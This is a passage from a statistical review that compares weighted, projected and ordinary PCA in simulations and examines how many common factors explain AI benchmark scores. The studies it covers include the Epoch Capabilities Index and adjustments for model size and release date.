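Lyu and Yuan simulated noise that makes ordinary PCA find the wrong factors. Their tables have 100 rows and three factors, each with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring columns. Each factor adds a variance of about 144 along its own direction, but the noise has a variance of 220 in three other directions. PCA therefore tends to pick the noise, and adding columns does not help.

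The errors of ordinary PCA stayed large in tables with 120 to 560 columns. Weighted PCA, which here multiplied each column only by its neighbours, had smaller errors that generally fell as columns were added. The pattern was the same when the noise had heavier tails and a correlation of 0.18 between neighbouring columns.

Lyu and Yuan did not include projected PCA in this comparison, but we can estimate when it would have helped. Projecting onto ten characteristics unrelated to the three noisy directions would reduce the extra variance in those directions to about a tenth of its original size. The factors would then dominate if the characteristics explained more than about 15% of the squared loadings. If the characteristics matched the noisy directions, projection would keep the noise.

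A second set of simulations used milder noise, with each row's variance drawn at random between 1 and 20. In half of the settings, every pair of rows also had a noise covariance of 0.6. Lyu and Yuan compared PCA with a method that uses weights chosen from the data and with HeteroPCA, which corrects for unequal noise variances. The table gives the average error of the estimated factors, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2.45 means no relation to the true factors.

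| Noise between rows | Rows × columns | Weighted PCA | Ordinary PCA | HeteroPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 100 × 250 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Correlated | 100 × 1,000 | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.699 |
| Correlated | 200 × 250 | 0.562 | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Uncorrelated | 100 × 250 | 0.686 | 0.722 | 0.704 |
| Uncorrelated | 200 × 250 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.500 |

Weighted PCA estimated the factors best in every case, but the gains were modest. An error of 0.845 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.94 with the true factors, and an error of 0.744 to about 0.95. In the first case, the gain was larger for the loadings, whose error fell by 18%, from 0.660 to 0.539. With uncorrelated noise, HeteroPCA estimated the loadings best. All of these factors were well above the detection threshold. With 100 rows and 250 columns, their signal strength was about 14 times the average noise variance,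 and the threshold was 0.63 times.

Lyu and Yuan's procedure for choosing the weights from the data had mixed results. They ranked ten candidate weightings by their true error in estimating the loadings and checked which one the procedure selected. A random choice would be among the best three 30% of the time. The procedure's choice was among the best three in 26% to 44% of runs with correlated noise, but in at most 24% with uncorrelated noise. With uncorrelated noise and 100 rows, it avoided the three worst candidates in only 38% to 58% of runs, compared with 70% for a random choice. The candidates may have performed so similarly in that case that the ranking mattered little.

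Lyu and Yuan also hid entries in a table of 121 US economic indicators over 777 months and predicted them from the rest. With 10% of the entries hidden and one factor, the squared error as a share of the total was 0.165 for both weighted and ordinary PCA. With three factors, both errors rose, but less for weighted PCA (0.450) than for ordinary PCA (0.697). Lyu and Yuan warn against using this comparison to choose the number of factors, because it can penalise noisy extra factors.

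### How AI benchmark tables compare

Tables of AI scores are usually smaller than these. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. The table in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) has 23 cybersecurity tasks but only ten models, and its first principal component explained 95% of the variance.

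Missing scores can shrink a table further. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), only 19 models had complete scores on a core set of five benchmarks. Fan and colleagues excluded roughly a third of S&P 500 stocks by requiring complete price data.

| Data | Rows (p) | Columns (T) | p/T | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, stock returns | 337 | 63 | 5.3 | Unequal, correlated between companies |
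| Fan and colleagues, simulations | 20–500 | 10 or 50 | 0.4–50 | In the stock-based design, correlated between rows but not columns |
| Lyu and Yuan, simulations | 100 or 200 | 120–1,000 | 0.1–0.8 | Unequal, mostly independent between columns |
| Typical AI benchmark table | 8–56 | 50 to several hundred | About 1 or less | Unequal, possibly shared by related models |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 23 | 10 | 2.3 | Partly from the scoring procedure |
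| Test items of Zhou and colleagues | 16,108 | 15 | 1,074 | Pass or fail, so variance depends on the pass rate |

A typical benchmark table has more columns than rows, like Lyu and Yuan's simulations, but it has far fewer rows than those simulations. The closest projected PCA simulations have T = 50 and a few dozen rows, where theory predicts little gain from projection if the factors are strong. The cybersecurity table resembles the simulation with T = 10 and p = 20. The table of test items has about as few columns as the simulations in which projection helped most, but over 30 times as many rows as the largest of them.

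The signal of general ability in AI scores is often so strong that the choice of method hardly matters. If one factor explains 75% of the variance of ten benchmarks and the noise is equal and independent across them, the factor's signal strength is 30. With 156 models, the ordinary PCA estimate would then have a correlation of 0.98 with the true factor, as high as if every loading were known.

The simulations do not cover the more useful case of a weak second factor in a small benchmark table. With 40 benchmarks and 100 models, ordinary PCA needs a signal strength above 0.63 to detect a factor, while projection onto six columns needs 0.24 if the characteristics explain the loadings completely. A simulation with a second factor whose strength lies between these values, and with noise shared by models from the same developer, would test whether projection can find it under realistic conditions.

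## Evidence from capability leaderboards

Researchers who look for common factors in AI capability scores have found anywhere from one to eight, even though their score tables share many benchmarks. General ability accounts for much of the variance in most of these tables, so the researchers disagree mainly about whether other, smaller factors exist and how strong they are.

### The first studies

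In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the first factor analysis of language models, using the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language tests. The Hull method, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, gave three factors. They named these comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

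These three factors do not rule out a general one. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, so the leading eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is at least 1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.6, or 58% of the total variance. Burnell and colleagues rotated the factors, which spread this shared variance over all three and left none dominant.

The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next best model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. The top two account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. They were the largest models in the sample with extra training in following instructions, so the factor may partly reflect how OpenAI trained them. A second, Bayesian analysis produced nearly the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models.

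Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many were near-copies of one another, so they removed models with very similar scores or names until 591 remained. Their 12 tests included HellaSwag, GSM8K and groups of subjects from MMLU. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability.

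Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors beneath a general factor, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. Their final model has a general factor that explains 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for the six tests of knowledge and reading. They also had to allow extra correlations within three pairs of tests, such as European and US history.

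The smaller factor's signal is well above the detection threshold. Its mean loading of 0.50 on six tests implies that its squared loadings sum to at least 1.5. Even if noise made up half of each test's variance, the signal strength would be at least 3, about 20 times the threshold of 0.14. Parallel analysis probably missed the factor because the general factor left too little variance. The remaining eigenvalues sum to at most 3.0, and the second alone would have had to exceed about 1.2.

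In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components for forecasting. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

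Their method links training compute to performance on a new task in two steps, shown here for one component:

ability = a × log(compute) + b

log-odds of the task score = c × ability + d

The constants a and b depend on the model family, and c and d depend on the task. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but they share one relationship between ability and scores. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). The second step needs only benchmark scores, so it also works for models whose developers don't disclose their training compute.

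Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and found that the prediction depended mainly on programming ability. A component can therefore help predict performance on a particular task even if it explains little of the variance across all benchmarks.

### Eight factors and one factor

Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in their table of 60 models and 44 tasks. They averaged each score over three prompts, and an AI judge marked the 19 tasks with free-text answers. They chose the number of factors by combining the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. The factors included general language understanding, reading long documents, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

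Some of the eight factors are weak. The one for social and ethical judgment, for example, has no loading above 0.38 in absolute value. Its two largest positive loadings are on CivilComments (a test of recognising toxic comments) and MMLU, and its two largest negative ones are on BigBench and on summarising news articles. This pattern is hard to interpret as a single skill.

Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their solution by removing 30% of the models at random. Each factor reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. Refitting with six or seven factors instead of eight moved the solution by 43 to 60 degrees. With nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant and the original eight moved by less than 26 degrees. These results suggest that the eight factors describe this table consistently. But the refitted tables share most of their scores with the original, so a quirk of one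 AI judge or one group of related models could remain in every refit.

Maimon and colleagues also compared several overall scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. For the 13 models with both kinds of data, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A similar aggregate of principal components reached only 0.28, which they take as evidence for factor analysis. But the plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86. Averaging the factors gives a minor contrast between tasks as much weight as general ability, so it may produce a poor overall score whichever method is used to find the factors. With only 13 models, all of these correlations are imprecise.

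*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reached the opposite conclusion using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. As with Ilić and Gignac's data, a second factor was unlikely to be kept, because it would have had to explain more than half of the remaining variance.

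The same study also gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. Scores on one of them, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles. The 0.87 figure comes from only six models. These results weakly suggest that standard benchmarks may show one factor partly because they leave out tests that would reveal another.

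### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single factor and uses it to compare models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks with the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of a score are α_b C_m − α_b D_b, so this is a one-factor model with C_m as the factor and α_b as the loading.

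Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 19% of a full table. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to compare how hard those benchmarks are. Suppose model A scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of one. The log-odds are 2 and −1, so the new benchmark is three units harder. If model B has only a score of 73% on the new benchmark, its log-odds are 1, which puts it two units above A. The formula then predicts that B would score about 98% on the old benchmark.

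The full calculation works like this:

1. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and drop models with fewer than four benchmarks.
2. Start with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one.
3. Adjust all the values together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. Fix the scale. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The Rosetta Stone paper therefore sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.
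5. Rescale the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results for one model can slightly change other models' scores. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI found that the leading score on the index had climbed by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from its daily work.

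### What one number misses

The index would give every model a single number even if capabilities had several dimensions, so the evidence for one factor has to come from how well that number fits the benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the Rosetta Stone model explained 81% of the variance on average. Its errors differed between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

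Epoch AI also calculates indices for some domains on the same scale as its general index, so a model with no special strengths should have about the same score on each. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Differences of a few points could be noise, since the 90% intervals for leading models' general scores are about six points wide.

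Epoch AI looked for further dimensions by running PCA on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and had only positive weights. The second had its largest positive weights on four tests of AI agents (The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment). Its largest negative weights were on two vision tests (VideoMME and VPCT) and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

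Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that developers have to work on different skills separately, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component may describe little more than the difference between two developers' products. Several of the ten models at the extremes are successive versions of the same system, so they provide less evidence than ten independent models would.

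Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened the pattern. If a Claude model has no OSWorld score, for example, the estimate may come largely from other Claude models. To account for this, a parallel analysis would have to delete the same entries from its random tables and fill them in the same way.

An August 2026 extension of the index replaces the single capability axis with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of humans as test-takers. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot fit both.

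Only 6% of the table was filled, so the data alone did not determine these axes. Repeated fits gave different axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. The benchmarks that best define the fourth axis have no results from models released after mid-2024, so this axis may partly reflect when people used those tests rather than a separate ability.

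### Why the number of factors varies

| Study | Models and benchmarks | Rule for the number of factors | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method | 3 | 82% in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general and 1 smaller | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Share of variance | 3 components | Nearly 80% for the first, 97% in total |
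| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 | At least 85% in total |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores, benchmarks since 2023 | Parallel analysis | 1, with a borderline second | About half for the first |

Studies can find different numbers of factors in similar correlations. HellaSwag and GSM8K have a correlation of 0.50 in Burnell and colleagues' data and 0.58 in Ilić and Gignac's. Burnell and colleagues assign them to separate factors, comprehension and reasoning, while Ilić and Gignac have both load on the general factor. The two teams mainly differ in how they divide the shared variance. Kearns also found a single factor in Open LLM Leaderboard data with a plain factor analysis, and Zhu reports that this factor explained 72% of the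 shared variance.

Part of the gap between one factor and eight comes from the rule used to choose the number of factors. In a table of pure noise the same size as Maimon and colleagues' table, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 and pass the Kaiser rule. Parallel analysis would require the first eigenvalue to exceed about 3.4, or 8% of the total variance. Parallel analysis would probably have kept fewer than eight factors in their data, but it might also have missed real ones.

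The factors that an analysis can find also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues' factor for long documents has loadings of about 0.8 or more on eight tasks that require reading a supplied text. This factor could not be found on a leaderboard with only one such task, because the task's variance would look like noise specific to that benchmark. Burnell and colleagues could find a language-modelling factor because HELM includes several tests of text prediction, which most current leaderboards omit.

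The general factor also explains more of the variance when the models span a wider range of ability. Suppose it explains 75% in a broad sample. If we keep only mid-range models, with half the spread in ability, the general factor's variance falls to a quarter of what it was. If the models still differ as much in other ways, its share of the total drops to 43% on the same benchmarks, and smaller factors become easier to detect. Ruan and colleagues' first component is large partly because they included models with very different amounts of training compute.

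### What this leaves for projection

The first factor is strong. Even if it explained only half the variance of 25 benchmarks, as in Epoch AI's PCA, its signal strength would be 25, assuming equal and independent noise. With 50 models, ordinary PCA would recover it almost perfectly, so projection could improve the estimate very little.

General ability is harder to measure among the leading models. In Epoch AI's scores up to early August 2026, which range from 54 to 162, the top four models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were within 1.5 points of one another. If the spread of ability in the example shrank tenfold, the signal strength would fall from 25 to 0.25. That is below the threshold of 1.58 for ten models, so PCA would fail.

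In that case, a plain average would still have a correlation of about 0.45 with ability, as would an average that uses weights from a broader set of models. The ECI already draws on a broader set because it estimates its slopes from all models together. Projection onto several characteristics would be worthwhile for ranking the leaders only if it did better than these simple alternatives.

Projection is better suited to second factors, and Epoch AI's second component is a natural test case. An analyst could use three columns: a constant, a marker for agent tasks and a marker for vision tasks. With 25 benchmarks, these columns would lower the detection threshold if they explained more than 35% of the squared loadings. If the markers covered only the four agent tests and two vision tests with the largest weights, they would explain at least 74% of the squared weights that Epoch AI reports.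 That figure is too optimistic because the markers are chosen using the weights. If the agent marker also covered four tests with weights of zero, the share would still be about 47%.

A fair test would define the markers in advance and apply them to models outside Epoch AI's analysis. It would also include models from several developers besides Anthropic and OpenAI, because projection would recover a difference between those two companies' models as easily as a difference in skill.

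Maimon and colleagues' smaller factors would be harder to recover, because obvious task characteristics do not always predict their loadings. GPQA and MedQA are both multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge, but they load on different factors. MRPC and QNLI, two language tests from the same suite, also load on different factors. Yet a summarising task and a mathematics test share a factor, which Maimon and colleagues interpret as precision. With 44 tasks, five columns would have to explain 34% of a factor's squared loadings to lower the threshold. Columns for subject and answer format may not explain that much for these factors, so the analyst would need ratings of what each task demands.

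## Evidence from adjusting for size and date and from held-out prediction

The general factor in leaderboard scores may partly measure how large or how new a model is, because larger and newer models score higher on most benchmarks. Kearns removed the influence of size from the scores, and Zhu removed the influence of release date. Both then tested whether their factors could predict a benchmark withheld from the analysis.

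### Projection keeps the trend and adjustment keeps the rest

Adjusting for a characteristic is the reverse of projecting onto it. Suppose the units are AI models and release date is their only characteristic. Regressing each benchmark's scores on date splits them into fitted values and residuals. Projected PCA analyses the fitted values, and date adjustment analyses the residuals. If P is now the T × T projection matrix built from the models' dates, the split is exact:

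YY' = YPY' + Y(I − P)Y'

The first term on the right contains the covariances of the fitted values and the second contains those of the residuals, both multiplied by T, so the two methods divide all the covariance between them.

Suppose that models A to E in the invented table of four benchmarks came out one year apart. Their scores then rise by 9.7 points a year in maths, 6.0 in science, 8.0 in coding and 1.9 in reading. These slopes are close to the true loadings of 10, 6, 8 and 2 because true ability also rises by one unit per model. Release date accounts for 94% of the total variance. Adjusting for date would remove that share and leave the other 6%, which is all noise, even though the ability behind the scores is real.

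| | Projection onto size or date | Adjustment for size or date |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysed | Fitted values | Residuals |
| Question | How strongly does each benchmark follow the trend? | Do models of the same size or date still differ in a common way? |
| Factor value of a model | Its position on the trend | Its departure from the trend |
| Main risk | Unrelated skills that improve together look like one | Real ability disappears along with the trend |

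Projection onto a straight line in date can find only one factor, date itself. In their work on bond returns, Fan and colleagues state the general rule that a linear regression needs at least as many characteristics as factors. Curved functions relax this limit. For example, if maths scores had levelled off just as scores on agent tasks began to rise quickly, date and its square together could recover two factors.

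Projection also doesn't have to discard each model's departure from the trend. Fan and colleagues use the fitted values only to estimate the loadings, and then apply those loadings to the original scores:

f̂(t) = Λ̂'y(t)/p

This assumes the loadings are scaled so that Λ̂'Λ̂/p is the identity matrix. The estimate f̂(t) includes the trend and the departure from it, so subtracting the trend shows how unusual model t is for its date. They also provide a test of whether all the departures are zero, the counterpart of the earlier test of Γ = 0.

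### Adjusting for size

Kearns used 4,395 open models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice problems such as detecting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and recognising shapes from code. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to the logarithm of the parameter count, with a floor to account for lucky guesses. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask.

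Subtracting the fitted curves lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The leading eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the total) to 9.34 (49%). A strong common factor therefore remained among models of similar size.

We can check whether a fall of this size makes sense. If two scores have a correlation of ρ and size explains a share r² of each, the correlation left after adjustment is

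(ρ − r²)/(1 − r²)

With ρ = 0.64 and r² = 0.30, which is near the middle of the range for the subtasks, the correlation remaining after adjusting for size is 0.49. For size to account for all of the correlation, it would have to explain 64% of the variance of every subtask. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train models of equal size on very different amounts of data. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from scale.

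Kearns draws a stronger conclusion. In a plain factor analysis with five factors, the largest carried 72% of the shared variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on it. Kearns considers this factor a proxy for size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

capability(k,t) = w(k) × log size(t) + remainder(k,t)

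score(i,t) = loading(i,1) × capability(1,t) + … + loading(i,5) × capability(5,t) + noise(i,t)

Here score(i,t) is the log-odds of the subtask score, adjusted for guessing. The first line has the same form as projected PCA with models as units. The three largest factors in this model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so a single factor no longer dominated.

However, the dominant factor had already split up when Kearns replaced the raw scores with log-odds, so including size does not explain that change. When Kearns fitted the same log-odds scores without size, the three largest factors carried 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the new factors' variance, so they were not independent of it. Because the model allows factors to be correlated, a general ability could still lie behind all of them.

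Adding size improved one measure of fit and slightly worsened another. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better), but the model's approximation error rose from 0.062 to 0.068. These results are good evidence that size helps predict scores but weak evidence that the general factor is an illusion.

Other studies find different links between model size and their factors. Kearns reports that size explained about 25% of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in an earlier version of the same leaderboard. Of the eight factors in Maimon and colleagues, only the one for truthfulness and following instructions correlated noticeably with size (0.72), and this was mainly due to one model, Gemini-1.5-Pro.

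Size may also affect some skills more than others. Cai and colleagues fitted their model to 285 language models from 170 families and chose four skills, each tied to one benchmark. A larger number in the table means the skill rises faster with the logarithm of model size or training data.

| Skill | Effect of size | Effect of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | 0.19 | 0.32 |
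| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Mathematics depends more on the amount of training data, while common sense depends more on model size. Adjusting only for size would therefore leave much of the effect of training data in the mathematics scores, where it could look like a separate mathematical ability. A linear projection onto the three predictors that Cai and colleagues use (size, data and their product) could recover at most three of the four skills.

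### Adjusting for release date

Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every benchmark itself. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 421 that had scores on at least eight of the 13 benchmarks with enough coverage, and then dropped one benchmark, a test of image understanding. The main analyses use the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 remaining benchmarks.

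Four of the 12 benchmarks represent economically valuable work. GDPval compares the quality of work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work at a computer's command line, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests the use of software tools in conversations with a simulated user. Zhu wanted to know whether these benchmarks measure something the academic ones do not. Fifty-nine minutes before capturing the data, Zhu saved an analysis plan that set four hypotheses with numerical thresholds. The second had two parts.

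| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| The leading factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, more than of any other factor | 50.5%, met |
| Date adjustment weakens the leading factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load most | Not met |
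| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval excludes zero and most of the four improve | Met with linear regression |

The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept one factor. Zhu still measured the leading factor's share in a three-factor solution, because the share is always 100% in a one-factor solution.

The near miss on date adjustment is weak evidence by itself. The 95% interval for the fall in the share runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true change could be zero or twice the threshold. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. Zhu also based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's study, taking the change from 72% to 41% to be the effect of adjusting for size.

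The leading factor's share is also an awkward measure of what date explains, because it is a ratio. Among 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. A regression on both can't remove less variance than a regression on date alone, so the smaller factors must have lost variance too, which kept the leading factor's share of the remaining variance higher. Zhu suggests instead that date and compute divide the variance they share, but that wouldn't explain the smaller drop. The amount of variance removed from each benchmark would be easier to interpret.

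A straight line in date may also fail to capture the whole trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a more flexible curve to Open LLM Leaderboard scores. It estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given size and date, and lets the effect of size change between earlier and later periods. Residuals from such a curve would show how far a model falls short of the best models of its size and date, rather than how it compares with the average.

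After date adjustment, parallel analysis again kept one factor, so there was no separate economic factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks all loaded on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But the loadings were imprecise, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench. The factor, if it is real, is also broader than economic work, because a difficult version of Terminal-Bench that Zhu had classed as scientific coding loaded on it at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, loaded at 0.69.

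### Why neither method identifies a cause

Release date is a proxy for whatever changed between older and newer models. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that open models' benchmark scores were most strongly related to their size and release date. The paper attributes the effect of date partly to better training methods and partly to more training data, which grew from about one trillion tokens for the first LLaMA model to about 15 trillion for the latest models it covers.

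Size has a similar problem, because a developer with more money can train a larger model but can also buy better data and hire more engineers. Developers may also withhold models that do badly in internal tests, so the models of a given size on a leaderboard are not a random sample of all models of that size. Kearns therefore describes the structured model as purely observational, although size affects capabilities in its equations.

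The invented table shows why more of the same data would not help. Developers could have produced the same scores by improving four unrelated skills at steady rates, because a shared trend is enough to make scores correlate. Projection would still find one factor, and adjustment would still leave only noise. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher could train models of different sizes on the same data with the same methods. Date can't be isolated this way, but a researcher could vary what it stands for, such as the amount of training data.

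### Predicting a withheld benchmark

The share of variance explained is a weak test of a factor. It never falls when an analyst adds another component, and noise alone can make it large, as in the invented table with abilities shrunk tenfold.

Predicting withheld scores is a harder test for a factor. If an analyst estimates the factors without a given benchmark, noise specific to that benchmark cannot help to predict its scores. If the analyst also withholds some models, a chance pattern among the remaining models will usually not predict the scores of the withheld ones. A factor passes only if it captures something that extends to new scores, but that may still be a quirk the benchmarks share, such as the biases of a single AI judge, rather than an ability.

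Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, use this idea to choose the number of factors. They withhold some rows and columns, fit a factor model to the rest, and predict the entries where the withheld rows and columns meet. In their simulations, this method came close to the best possible number of factors more reliably than parallel analysis or several rules from econometrics.

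Their aim is to recover the signal in the table, not to count the true factors, and these can call for different numbers. Owen and Wang describe some factors as harmful: PCA can detect them, but estimates them so badly that including them makes the recovered signal worse. With ideal noise, adding a component improves the recovered signal only if

S > ½ × (1 + p/T + √((1 + p/T)² + 12p/T))

For 12 benchmarks and 96 models, this is a signal strength of 1.39, about four times the detection threshold of 0.35. A real factor with a signal strength between 0.35 and 1.39 would look useless in such a test. A regression on the factor is less strict because it can give a poorly estimated factor a small weight instead of including it in full.

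Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied a related test to a much larger leaderboard table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the scores filled in. They hid known scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the lowest error, and did so again on a log-odds scale when they predicted newer models from older ones. Their final method had a median error of 4.6 points. They note that scores can differ by one to three points between runs and by more than five between testing setups, so this error is already close to the limits of the data.

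This is better evidence for a second factor than their other finding, that two components explain over 90% of the variance in the parts of the table without gaps. One of those parts has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Five components explain all the variance in a table with six models, so the first two would explain at least 40% even if the scores were pure noise.

The second factor contrasts long-document and coding tests with tests of competition mathematics and web-search agents. The mathematics tests AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 are newer than some of the coding tests, such as MBPP+, so the factor may partly reflect date, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not adjust for.

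### How leakage makes prediction look too good

Leakage occurs when information about the withheld scores gets into the prediction. The obvious form is to estimate the factors from the full table and hide the target only afterwards. Zhu avoids this with the following procedure:

1. Remove the target benchmark from the table.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one aside.
3. Use only the other four groups to standardise the scores, fit the factors and calculate the weights that turn scores into factor values.
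4. Apply those weights to the configurations that were set aside, using their scores on the other 11 benchmarks.
5. Train a regression on the four groups to predict the target, and choose its settings by cross-validation within those groups.
6. Predict the target for the fifth group, then repeat until each group has had its turn.

Near-duplicates are a less obvious form of leakage. If one version of a model is in the training data and another is in the test data, the method can predict well by matching them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore keep one setting per model and one version of each benchmark. When Cai and colleagues predict a large model's scores from smaller members of its family, they also remove other models of the same size derived from it. Nearly all of their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual scores.

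### What the factors predicted

Kearns withheld each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression to predict scores on the withheld subtask from these estimates, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on that subtask, and tested it on the top 20%. This test requires extrapolating to stronger models, as forecasting future systems would.

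| Predictors | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both sets of factors predicted far better than size alone, so they contain a good deal of information that size does not. The structured model had lower errors on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error between the two sets was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treated the two sets of errors as independent samples, but comparing them subtask by subtask also gives a non-significant result (p of about 0.18). About 70% of the difference comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, and without it the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

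Even if the structured model had performed clearly better, that would not have shown that including size helped, because the model also used factor analysis instead of PCA and log-odds instead of raw scores. Kearns did not test these changes separately.

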